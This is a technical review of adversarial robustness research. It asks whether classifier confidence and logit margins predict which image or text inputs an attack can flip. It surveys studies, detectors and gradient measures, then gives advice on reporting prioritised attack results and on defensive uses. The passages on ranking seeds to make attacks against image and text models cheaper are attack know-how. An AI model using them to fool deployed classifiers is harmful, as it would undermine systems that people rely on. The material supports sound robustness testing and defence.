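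The last layer computes each logit as a linear function of the features that the earlier layers extract. The distance formula for linear models with several classes is therefore exact here, with distances measured between features instead of inputs. If every pair of classes has weights the same distance apart, the formula divides every logit gap by the same number. The runner-up's boundary is then the nearest, and the distance to it is proportional to the logit margin.

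Real class weights are only roughly equidistant. To see whether this matters, Ngnawé and colleagues ranked the images for 26 models by exact distance in feature space instead of by logit margin. The rank correlation with the input margin changed by at most 0.04. The logit margin is also much quicker to compute, because it doesn't require a search over every rival class.

Top probability is a looser guide to the same distance. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives bounds for one vision transformer, a type of image classifier. These imply that an input with a confidence of 0.9 is between about 2.3 and 5.1 from the nearest boundary in feature space, and one with a confidence of 0.6 is between about 0.4 and 3, so the more confident input could be closer. The ranges overlap partly because top probability also depends on the lower-ranked classes.

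The second step, from the features back to the input, is more speculative. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the earlier layers preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor. In their tests, images that needed larger perturbations also moved further in feature space, and images that moved further had larger logit margins. Those correlations fit the explanation but don't rule out others.

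### Why a Lipschitz bound is not enough

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, so it guarantees a minimum distance from an input to the decision boundary. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* gives one version of this guarantee. If the logits move by at most L times the L2 size of the perturbation, no perturbation of size ε can flip an input whose logit margin exceeds √2 × L × ε.

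The guarantee sets a minimum distance to the boundary but no maximum, so an input with a larger logit margin can still be closer to the boundary than one with a smaller margin. Suppose a model's logit margin can change by at most 20 per unit of distance. The steep input, with a margin of 1.0, must then be at least 0.05 from the boundary, and the shallow input, with a margin of 0.4, at least 0.02. Their actual distances, 0.05 and 0.20, meet both minimums, but the steep input is closer despite its larger margin. To guarantee the right order, a model would also need a limit on how slowly its logit margin falls on the way to the boundary.

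### The test on adversarially trained models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, most of them from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attack. They estimated input margins with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and set no limit on perturbation size so that all 10,000 test images would get an estimate. To check the estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255, then compared it with the robust accuracy AutoAttack gives when perturbations are limited to 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

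In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so 50 per cent is no better than chance. False alarms are the share of robust images whose margins fall below a cut-off set to catch 95 per cent of the vulnerable ones.

| Models | Limit | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 models | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93 to 98% | 13 to 33% |
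| CIFAR-10, XU80 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, DI0 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 models | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94 to 98% | 12 to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 models | L2, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 96 to 99% | 6 to 22% |
| ImageNet, 5 models | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91 to 96% | 25 to 36% |

(The text of the paper gives the highest correlation as 0.86, slightly above the highest figure in its results table.)

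A Kendall correlation of 0.75 means that the logit margin ranks about seven in eight pairs of images correctly. Using the margin to choose images can greatly increase an attacker's success rate. Suppose that half of 1,000 images are vulnerable, and that a cut-off selects 95 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the rest. The attacker would then try 575 images, 475 of them vulnerable. A strong attack would succeed on up to 83 per cent of these, compared with 50 per cent of images picked at random.

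The strength of the relation did not depend on how robust the model was. One model with 37 per cent robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.75, while XU80, with 64 per cent, had 0.43. A tester therefore can't use a good robustness score as evidence that the ranking will work.

The ImageNet correlations were nearly as strong as the others, although they come from only 1,000 images per model. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are therefore unlikely to explain by themselves why target-loss ordering did poorly there.

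These correlations may be a little higher than a tester would get, because Ngnawé and colleagues included images that the models misclassified, which a tester would drop before the attack. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues found in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones. Models also tend to have low confidence on misclassified images, so including them probably makes the two rankings agree more.

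The cut-offs varied widely between models. Catching 95 per cent of the vulnerable images at 8/255 required a logit-margin cut-off of 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 model and 11.04 for another. At those cut-offs, the leading class is about three times as probable as the runner-up in the first model and about 60,000 times as probable in the second, so the second model's vulnerable images include some that are high-confidence by almost any standard.

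This variation also makes logit margins risky for comparing models. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compares training methods this way and reports that those giving more weight to important training images produce models whose logit margins cluster near zero. The small margins may well indicate that these models are weaker, but they could also reflect a smaller logit scale.

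### The two models with a weak relation

Ngnawé and colleagues don't explain why DI0 and XU80 were exceptions, but both models come from training methods that try to enlarge input margins directly. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes the method behind DI0. For each correctly classified image, it searches for the shortest perturbation that flips the prediction, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit for every image. It then adjusts the model to classify the perturbed image correctly, and stops doing this once the image's margin reaches a set maximum.

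The method may weaken the relation between logit margin and input margin because, for correctly classified images, it trains the model at the boundary and does little to directly constrain the logits of the unmodified image. Two images could then have similar input margins but quite different logit margins. This explanation is at best partial, because a model that appears to be the L2 counterpart of DI0 had a correlation of 0.66.

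The features of both models still contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict an image's input margin from a model's features, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated by attacking them. They call the prediction a pseudo-margin.

| Model | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
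| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

The pseudo-margin was a clear improvement, but it still ranked images less well than the plain logit margin did on the other models. It also requires full access to the model and thousands of attacks before the first prediction, so it makes sense only for ranking many more images than that.

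### Undefended models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested only models trained for robustness, and their results don't carry over to undefended ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that on four undefended CIFAR-10 models, projected gradient descent (PGD) changed 98 per cent of predictions at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and all of them at 8/255. Even a perfect ranking of the images could therefore raise the success rate only from 98 to 100 per cent at 4/255, and it couldn't raise it at all at 8/255, where no image is robust.

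Other research also finds that nearly every input lies close to the decision boundary. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), a single small perturbation flipped almost all the samples when it was added to inputs of one class and subtracted from inputs of the other. The perturbation size needed hardly changed as network width varied from 100 to 8,000.

Mickisch and colleagues measured the margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The average margin rose sharply after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. Ordinary training increases the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so confidence usually rises. A later version of an undefended model can therefore be more confident than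 an earlier one, yet have inputs that are easier to flip. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline in the margin.

Ranking inputs by confidence can still reduce the work of attacking an undefended model, as it did in the 2018 test on cat photographs. A tester who wants to know whether confidence predicts difficulty on such a model should therefore compare confidence with the number of queries or the size of the smallest successful perturbation, since the success rate at 8/255 would be uninformative.

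Long training may also weaken margin consistency in a robust model. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that when training continues well after a model has stopped making errors on its training data, each class's features tend to collapse towards a single point. This could erase the small differences between images, which carry the information about distance.

### Mild perturbations and worst-case ones

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) also looks at what happens when nobody is searching for a flip. It applies six mild changes to each image and asks whether predictions that survive them are more likely to be correct. Only one of the six, Gaussian noise, is random. The other five alter a given image in the same way every time. PGD is the worst-case perturbation in the study, because it searches for a change that makes the model fail. (It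 starts from a random point within the limit, but the search determines where it ends up.)

| Perturbation | Kind | CIFAR-10 predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast raised by 10% | Fixed | 2.5% |
| Brightness raised by 10% | Fixed | 2.8% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | Random | 6.1% |
| Slight blur | Fixed | 9.1% |
| Rotation by 2° | Fixed | 9.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | Fixed | 21.7% |
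| PGD, limit 4/255 | Worst-case | 98% |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | Worst-case | 100% |

The PGD figures come from different networks than the rest, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the noise typically changes a pixel by about 2.5/255, not far below PGD's smaller limit, but flips far fewer images. Mickisch and colleagues explain such a difference by the shape of the boundary, which is close in a few directions and farther away in most others, so random noise seldom points in a direction where it is close.

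The study derives a simple condition for a flip. For a rival class to overtake the leader, the leader's logit must fall and the rival's must rise by a combined amount at least equal to the logit margin. It follows that an image can flip only if

logit margin ≤ √2 × L2 norm of the change in the logits.

Under the mild perturbations, how much an image's logits changed was almost unrelated to its logit margin, so most of the images that flipped had small margins. This supports ranking images by logit margin when the perturbations are mild. But PGD chooses a perturbation separately for each image, and on an undefended model it can usually change the logits enough to flip even an image with a large margin.

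Confidence is only moderately related to how well a prediction holds up, even under mild changes. Across the study's models, the rank correlation between an image's logit margin and the share of the six changes that left its prediction the same ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) found that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, top probability was a poor guide to how often a prediction stays the same under random noise, with only a mild relation even for robust models. A high rank correlation between confidence and the input margin (the worst-case distance) therefore doesn't guarantee that confidence will rank inputs well for random noise.

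The 2026 study also turns its condition into a way of setting a high-confidence cut-off:

1. Apply the six changes to a separate set of images, which need no labels.
2. For each image, record √2 times the largest change in its logits.
3. Set the cut-off near the 95th percentile of these values, and certify any new image whose logit margin exceeds it.

If the new images resemble the separate set, the probability that an image is certified and then flips under any of the six changes is at most 5 per cent. The highest rate in 84 runs was 0.3 per cent. But the cut-off is strict, and it certified 23 per cent of images overall and only 1.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images on convolutional networks. It gives no protection against PGD, because the calibration does not measure how far an attack can move the logits.

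On the study's main question, stability was a worse guide to correctness than top probability. Top probability also failed on images that an attacker had already perturbed. PGD made the wrong class so probable that, at a limit of 8/255, the classifier was more confident on an attacked image than on a clean one about 98 per cent of the time. The adversarial images that Ngnawé and colleagues produced with FAB had very small logit margins, because FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that works and so stops just across the decision boundary. Adversarial images already in a pool could therefore appear at either end of a ranking by confidence.

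## Other ways to predict which inputs will flip

Measuring confidence takes at most one query per seed, but on some models confidence predicts the input margin poorly. Researchers have tried to predict how hard an input is to attack from other signals, including the features that local models extract, the gradient of the loss, and the results of attacking every input. Two studies by Raina and Gales directly compare one such predictor with confidence, on images and on text.

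### A detector trained on three local models

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, call an image attackable for a model if the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is below a strict threshold, and robust if it is above a much looser one. Images between the two thresholds belong to neither group. Like the split by confidence, this gives three groups, but the cut-offs apply to the measured difficulty of changing the prediction.

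Raina and Gales measured difficulty with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. They chose L-infinity thresholds of 0.05 and 0.39 after looking at how many images flipped at each perturbation size. A one-step attack often uses a larger perturbation than necessary, so an image that counts as robust here may still lie close to the decision boundary. When they switched to the stronger PGD attack, they lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10.

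Their detector works as follows:

1. Take three trained networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) and 10,000 images set aside from the training data.
2. Attack each image on each network and record the smallest perturbation that works.
3. For each network, train a small detector with one hidden layer to predict from the network's features whether an image is attackable. Train another to predict whether it is robust.
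4. To score a new image, run it through the three networks and average the three detectors' probabilities.

Raina and Gales also raise the average to a power, because fewer images are attackable on every model as the number of models grows. This doesn't change the order of the images, so it's unnecessary for ranking them.

They held out a fourth network, a Wide ResNet, as the target, and tested the detector on 10,000 new images. They compared the detector with the target's own confidence and with the average confidence of the three local networks. Neither the detector nor the average requires querying the target.

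### Reading the F1 scores

Raina and Gales report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the group) with recall (the share of the group that the predictor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are attackable, and a predictor flags 150 images, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.53, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.64.

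F1 depends on how common the group is. A predictor that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the group's share of the data, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.82 if 70 per cent of the images belong to the group and 0.02 if 1 per cent do. Raina and Gales give each predictor's best F1 over all cut-offs, and one cut-off flags everything, so no predictor can score below 2π/(1 + π). Scores in the table below can be compared within a row, but not between rows.

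| Images to find | Data | Target's own confidence | Average confidence of local models | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Robust on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| Robust on the target | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| Robust on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
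| Robust on all four models | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

Confidence found the attackable images about as well as the detector did, but these F1 scores don't show that either is good at it. The table is consistent with up to 73 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images being attackable, in which case flagging all 10,000 would also score 0.845. The best F1 may also come from a cut-off that selects most of the pool, whereas an attacker who wants twenty successes needs only the top-ranked images to be attackable.

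The average confidence of the local models came within about 0.01 of the target's own confidence on attackable images. An attacker who already has several local models could therefore rank seeds by this average without training a detector or using queries to score them. The saving may be smaller in practice, because all four networks were trained on the same benchmark and an attacker may not have the target's training data.

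Confidence did very badly at identifying the images that were robust on all four models, scoring 0.026. That score implies that the group contains at most about 130 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. If it contains 100, a tester would match the detector's score by flagging 100 images, 56 or 57 of them correctly, and would match the score for confidence by flagging 5,000 images, 66 of them correctly. Some of this gap comes from the definition of the group, since one model's confidence is weak evidence about three other models. But averaging the confidence of the three local models raised the score only to 0.074.

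The result is less clear for images that were robust on the target, whatever the other models did. The detector did better on CIFAR-100, but the target's confidence did better on CIFAR-10, by 0.501 to 0.435. Raina and Gales explain that the detector has no access to the target, while the confidence score comes from the target itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average confidence of the local models doesn't use the target either, and it scored 0.502.

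Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for an input's distance to the decision boundary. Their tests support a narrower conclusion, because they used only ordinary models and took the top probability as the confidence score. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margin ranked images well on most adversarially trained models. The images that are hardest to flip are also likely to be among those the classifier is most confident about, and the logit margin might have separated these better than the top probability did. A tester who can see the two largest probabilities should try the logit margin before training a detector.

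### The same detector against a stronger attack

A detector trained on FGSM is useful against other attacks only if the same images are easy to attack with them, which is mostly the case. Raina and Gales ranked images by how easy they were to attack and compared the ranking for FGSM with those for five other attacks. The Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree, ranged from 0.82 to 0.95.

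With PGD, the detector's F1 for attackable CIFAR-10 images was 0.797, compared with 0.776 for the average confidence of the local models and 0.694 for the target's own confidence. For images that were robust on all four models, the detector scored 0.233 and the target's confidence 0.005 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, they scored 0.048 and 0.008. These robust groups were very small, with at most about 30 images on CIFAR-100 and 40 on CIFAR-10.

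The thresholds may not suit another test. The PGD scores imply that at most 53 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images were attackable at 0.03, while the October 2026 study of mild perturbations found that PGD changed 98 per cent of predictions on undefended models at 4/255, or about 0.016. The two studies may have used different pixel scales, since many networks rescale pixels, or the eight-step PGD attack may have been weaker. Testers should choose thresholds from their own attack results instead of copying 0.05 and 0.39.

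### Text classifiers

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the comparison on text. They measured the size of a change by how far it moves the numerical vectors that represent the words and the whole sentence. Their main attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. They called a text attackable if TextFooler could flip the prediction within a distance of 0.15, and robust if the flip needed more than 0.35. The detectors learned from three language models (BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa), and the target was a fourth, Electra.

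| Texts to find | Data | Target's own confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | Film reviews, two classes | 0.244 | 0.461 |
| Attackable | Tweets, six emotions | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Robust | Film reviews, two classes | 0.448 | 0.476 |
| Robust | Tweets, six emotions | 0.099 | 0.220 |

The detector was better than confidence at finding attackable texts, most clearly on the film reviews. Because those reviews have only two classes, ranking them by logit margin or entropy would have given the same order as confidence.

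The detector's advantage on attackable texts disappeared when Raina and Gales switched to BAE, an attack that uses a language model to suggest replacement words. In identifying reviews that were attackable on all four models, the target's confidence, the average confidence and the detector each scored 0.555. On tweets they scored 0.583, 0.582 and 0.582. Scores this close probably mean that each predictor did best by flagging every text. If so, about 40 per cent of the texts were attackable and no predictor could separate them from the rest.

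The two attacks differ in which texts they flip easily. The Spearman correlation between their rankings was between 0.03 and 0.17, compared with at least 0.82 for the image attacks. Raina and Gales attribute this to the rules each attack follows. Most image attacks search the same set of small pixel changes, but each text attack has its own list of permitted replacements, so a nearby sentence that flips the model may be reachable by one attack but not another.

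The success rates on film reviews fit this explanation. With default settings, TextFooler flipped 76.1 per cent of the reviews that Electra had classified correctly. Three other attacks flipped between 60.7 and 73.9 per cent each, and the four together flipped 97.3 per cent. The other attacks therefore succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the reviews that TextFooler didn't flip. Anyone ranking texts by difficulty should name the attack the ranking applies to, and try several attacks before calling a text robust.

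### Counting zeros in the gradient

In *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) clip the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and calculate the percentage of its components that are zero. Inputs with a low percentage tended to be easier to attack. The paper supports this with a theoretical explanation for a linear model and experiments on deep networks.

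A first-order approximation gives some intuition. As *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) explains, a small attack can raise the loss by roughly ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For an L-infinity limit, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the components. If an input has d coordinates, a share s of the components are zero, and the rest have an average size of m, then

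largest rise in loss ≈ ε × d × (1 − s) × m.

Reducing the share of zeros from 80 to 20 per cent makes the possible rise four times as large if m stays the same. But m may differ between inputs, and a few large components can add as much as many small ones. The sum of the absolute values accounts for the size of the components and needs only the same gradient, so it would be a natural baseline to compare the count against.

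How closely the count follows confidence depends on the clipping. In a two-class linear model with cross-entropy loss, the gradient component for coordinate i has size (1 − p) × |wᵢ|, where p is the probability of the true class. If the model is right, p is its confidence. Suppose the weights have sizes 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and clipping sets every component below 0.08 to zero:

| Confidence | Component sizes before clipping | Share set to zero |
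|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 | 100% |

With this kind of clipping, the count is only a coarser version of the ranking by confidence. If clipping instead removes the components that would push a pixel outside its valid range, the count also depends on how many pixels are already fully dark or fully bright, which confidence doesn't measure. In a deep network, the gradient also varies from input to input in ways that confidence doesn't determine.

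A high share of zeros can come from softmax saturation rather than a distant boundary. In that case, the count may identify inputs that are hard only for attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient.

Karunanayake and colleagues found that inputs with the lowest percentages were on average 34.5 per cent more susceptible than randomly chosen ones across the datasets they tested. If this is a relative increase, it is possible only where random inputs flip less than about 74 per cent of the time, since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. This fits their finding that filtering helps most at small perturbation limits.

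The measure also transferred between model architectures, so an attacker can calculate it on a local model and filter the seeds before sending any queries to the target. Attacks with this filter outperformed a conventional attack using local substitute models by 44.9 per cent on average, and a conventional query-based attack by 30.4 per cent. None of these figures comes from a comparison with ranking by confidence, so they don't show that counting zeros is better than using the logit margin.

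### Inputs that flip more easily than their confidence suggests

The curve in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* gives the perturbation size to expect at each level of confidence. The researchers measured size as the average change per pixel that the Boundary Attack needed, and calculated

adversarial distance = measured change − change expected at that confidence.

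Suppose the curve predicts that an image with a confidence of 0.95 needs a change of 2.0 to flip, but the attack flips it with a change of only 0.5. Its adversarial distance is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. Another image, with a confidence of 0.70, has an expected change of 0.8 and a measured change of 0.6, so its adversarial distance is −0.2. The first image is easier to flip, even though its confidence is higher.

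The researchers wanted to find wrong predictions rather than inputs that were easy to flip. They tested three two-class image models, each with a deliberate weakness. The model for cats and dogs was trained on biased data, the one for male and female faces was trained on colour photographs but tested on grey-scale ones, and the one for shoes and other footwear was trained for too long and overfitted. In each run, they took 2,000 images with confidence above 0.65 and asked for the true labels of the 50 with the lowest adversarial distances. They then divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. For example, 50 images with a confidence of 0.9 should contain five errors, so finding ten gives a ratio of 2.

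On the cat and dog images, the ratio was about 4 after 20 labels and still above 2 after 50, while the other search methods stayed close to 1. The selected images had about the same confidence as randomly chosen ones, so the departures from the curve provided information that confidence did not. They also suggested a cause, which was that the model had trained without any black cats. Its errors were generally on dogs with light fur or against light backgrounds, which it confidently called cats.

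Adversarial distance can't reduce the work of attacking a pool, because calculating it requires an attack on every image. The researchers who use it call their search "query-efficient", but the queries they count are requests for a person to label an image. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a median of 4,555 model queries per image for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet. At that rate, attacking 2,000 images would take about nine million queries.

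A tester could still use the method in a pilot. Attacking about a hundred seeds would be enough for a rough curve, which gives an expected perturbation size for each remaining seed without any cut-offs. Seeds far below the curve are worth examining. If they share a visible feature, as the light-coloured dogs did, the tester can attack other high-confidence seeds that have it. Some of the largest departures from the curve will disappear when the tester drops seeds that the model already misclassifies, since these tend to lie close to the boundary.

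### Needs, costs and tests

The table includes three predictors from earlier sections: the number of steps in a local attack, the logit margin divided by its slope, and the pseudo-margin that Ngnawé and colleagues trained for models without margin consistency. No published study appears to compare all of these on the same seeds. For a pool of images, it makes sense to start with the logit margin if the target returns probabilities, and with the average confidence of local models if it returns only labels. Training a detector is worthwhile mainly for finding images that stay hard across several models.

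| Predictor | What it needs | Cost of ranking | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or logit margin | The target's probabilities | One query per seed | Ordinary and adversarially trained image models; text models (confidence only) |
| Average confidence of local models | Several local models | No target queries | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two text datasets |
| Local attack steps | Local models | One local attack per seed, no target queries | Batch attacks on image models |
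| Logit margin divided by slope | The target's gradients | One gradient per seed | Distance estimates on a small ship-or-plane network |
| Pseudo-margin | The target's features | Attacks on 5,000 training images, then one pass per seed | Two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models |
| Raina and Gales's detector | Features from several local models | For images, attacks on 10,000 images per local model; no target queries | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two text datasets, each with one held-out model |
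| Share of zeros in the gradient | Gradients from the target or a local model | One gradient per seed, no target queries if local | Several datasets, against random selection and two attack pipelines |
| Adversarial distance | The target's labels and confidence | A full attack on every seed | Three two-class image models, for finding wrong predictions |

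## Using the ranking to test and defend a model

Attacking the easiest inputs first finds failures quickly, but it inflates the success rate because attacks are most likely to fail on the inputs a tester skips. Testers can correct for this if they record how they chose the inputs. Defenders can use the same ranking to decide which inputs to review, train on or protect, but attackers can manipulate the confidence scores that the ranking depends on.

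### How the ranking distorts a success rate

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs in three confidence groups, and an attack on every input would give these results:

| Group | Inputs | Success rate | Inputs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Medium confidence | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| High confidence | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 26% | 260 |

A tester who attacks only the low group reports a success rate of 90 per cent, about three and a half times the true figure. A tester with enough budget to attack both the low and medium groups reports 190 successes out of 300, or 63 per cent. Both test the same model, so the difference comes entirely from the budget.

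If the tester attacks 50 inputs from each group, about 75 of the 150 attacks succeed, but that 50 per cent isn't the success rate for the whole pool. To estimate that rate, the tester has to weight each group's rate by its share of the pool, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26 per cent. This works if the tester picks inputs at random within each group and attacks some from every group. If the tester never attacks the high group, the overall rate could be anywhere from 19 per cent, if none of those 700 inputs flip, to 89 per cent, if all of them do.

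The high group affects the precision of the estimate most because it is the largest. With 50 attacks per group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Splitting the same 150 attacks into 13 low, 44 medium and 93 high reduces it to about 5. A tester who wants a precise estimate should therefore concentrate on the high group, which an attacker would leave until last. Attacks on those inputs use the most queries, though, so a tester with a fixed query budget may have to accept a less precise estimate.

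### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a success rate from a prioritised test only if the report gives:

- the size of each group, the number of inputs attacked in it and how the tester chose them
- the cut-offs, preferably as logit margins, and the rule that produced them
- the success rate in each group, with a weighted overall rate if the tester sampled every group
- the attack, the perturbation limit and the query limit per input
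- the total number of queries, including those used for scoring
- whether the tester removed inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

Scoring queries matter most when the attack uses few queries per input. If a tester scores 1,000 inputs with one query each and then attacks the 100 least confident with 200 queries each, scoring adds 5 per cent to the total number of queries. If the attack takes only 10 queries per input, scoring doubles the total.

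How a tester treats misclassified inputs can change the result more than which attack they choose. Ngnawé and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model with an accuracy of 59.2 per cent and a robust accuracy of 28.4 per cent. The attack therefore flipped 30.8 per cent of all images, or 52 per cent of those the model had classified correctly. A tester who counted misclassified images as successes would report a success rate of 72 per cent. This would inflate the low-confidence group's rate most, because models tend to have low confidence on the images they get wrong.

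Robust accuracy has the same ambiguity. Ngnawé and colleagues calculate it as a share of all the test images, whereas Zimmer and colleagues attack only images that the undefended model classifies correctly. The CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy is 28 per cent by the first definition and 48 per cent by the second.

### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 attacks

With a margin-consistent model, one whose logit margins rank inputs in the same order as their input margins, a tester can estimate robust accuracy on a large test set by attacking a small part of it. Ngnawé and colleagues use this procedure:

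1. Draw 500 of the 10,000 test images at random, attack each one and record the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
2. Mark an image as vulnerable if that perturbation is within the limit ε, and as robust otherwise.
3. Find the logit-margin cut-off that best reproduces the robust accuracy of the 500 images.
4. Calculate the logit margins of all 10,000 images. The estimate is the share that the model classifies correctly with a margin above the cut-off.

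This takes a twentieth of the attacks, plus one pass through the model for each image. The draw has to be random because nearly all of the 500 images with the smallest margins might be vulnerable, and attacking only those wouldn't show where the robust images begin.

In step 3, the researchers consider cut-offs that catch at least 80 per cent of the vulnerable images and choose the one with the smallest error on the sample. Always using a cut-off that catches 95 per cent would bias the estimate, because it would also exclude many robust images. For a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 68 per cent, the estimate would be roughly 57 per cent.

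Averaged over ten random samples, the estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the strongly margin-consistent models. For most models the average error was already below 2 percentage points with 300 images. The estimates were poor for DI0 and XU80, the two models whose logit margins ranked images badly.

A tester could also ignore the logit margins and report the robust accuracy of the random sample. With 300 images, that figure would be off by an average of 2.1 to 2.3 points for models with robust accuracies of 30 to 50 per cent, so an error just below 2 points is only a slight improvement. The gain would be much larger for a perfectly consistent model, because the correct cut-off would lie between two neighbouring images in the sample. With a sample of 500, only a few dozen of the 10,000 images would typically fall between those two, so the error would be a few tenths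 of a point.

A tester can use the same attacks to check whether the condition holds. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the estimated rank correlation between logit margin and input margin changed little with sample size, so the tester can estimate it from the 500 images before relying on the cut-off. If the correlation is low, the plain rate from the random sample is still valid.

Logit margins can also reveal differences between classes. In a strongly consistent model, classes with smaller input margins also had smaller logit margins, and the two margins were strongly correlated within every class. In a weakly consistent model, the correlation varied so much between classes that comparing their logit margins would have been misleading.

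### Sending low-margin inputs to review

A defender can set a cut-off on the logit margin and send every input below it to a person for review. This delays ordinary users, and the number affected can be large. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the main test by Ngnawé and colleagues had an accuracy of 92 per cent and a robust accuracy of 68 per cent. A cut-off that caught 95 per cent of its vulnerable images also caught 18 per cent of the robust ones, and would send between 37 and 43 per cent of ordinary, unattacked images to review. This is a range because the published figures don't include the number of misclassified images that were also vulnerable. For XU80, the same policy would send about 87 per cent of images to review.

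Reviewers would find no error in most of these images, because the model usually labels vulnerable images correctly. The most robust model misclassified only 8 per cent of all images, so at least about four in five of the reviewed images would already have the right label. A defender can review fewer images by lowering the cut-off, but would miss more vulnerable inputs.

Having a person review the inputs the model is least confident about makes those inputs less useful to an attacker, because they are the easiest to make the model misclassify and a person now sees them. Review is less reliable at catching inputs that an attacker has already altered, since some attacks leave the model very confident in the wrong label.

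A defender can also use the ranking to help choose which inputs to verify formally, by proving mathematically that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues note that methods guaranteed to give an answer are practical only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations, and that faster, approximate methods are also hard to apply to large models. The defender could attempt proofs only for inputs with large margins, which are more likely to pass, and run stronger attacks on the rest.

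### Training on the most attackable inputs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it requires an attack on every training image. Raina and Gales tested whether attacking only some of the images would be enough. They further trained the CIFAR-10 network that had been the target in their detector experiments, using adversarial versions of images from a set of 10,000. They chose the images at random, by the entropy of the network's own predictions, or by their detector, which they had trained using three other networks. They then attacked the retrained network with PGD at a limit of 0.03.

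Using the detector to choose which images to attack gave the most robust network for every fraction tested. Attacking the top 40 per cent was enough for gains in robustness reported as competitive, and would reduce the number of attacks during training from 10,000 to 4,000.

The result is promising, but Raina and Gales had trained the detector on attacks against the same 10,000 images, so the experiment doesn't show how well it selects new ones. Measuring the smallest perturbation for those images on three networks also takes 30,000 searches. That is more computation than the training saves, unless the defender reuses the detector or already has the measurements. Ranking by entropy needs only one pass per image, so it may take less computation overall, although it gives a less robust network.

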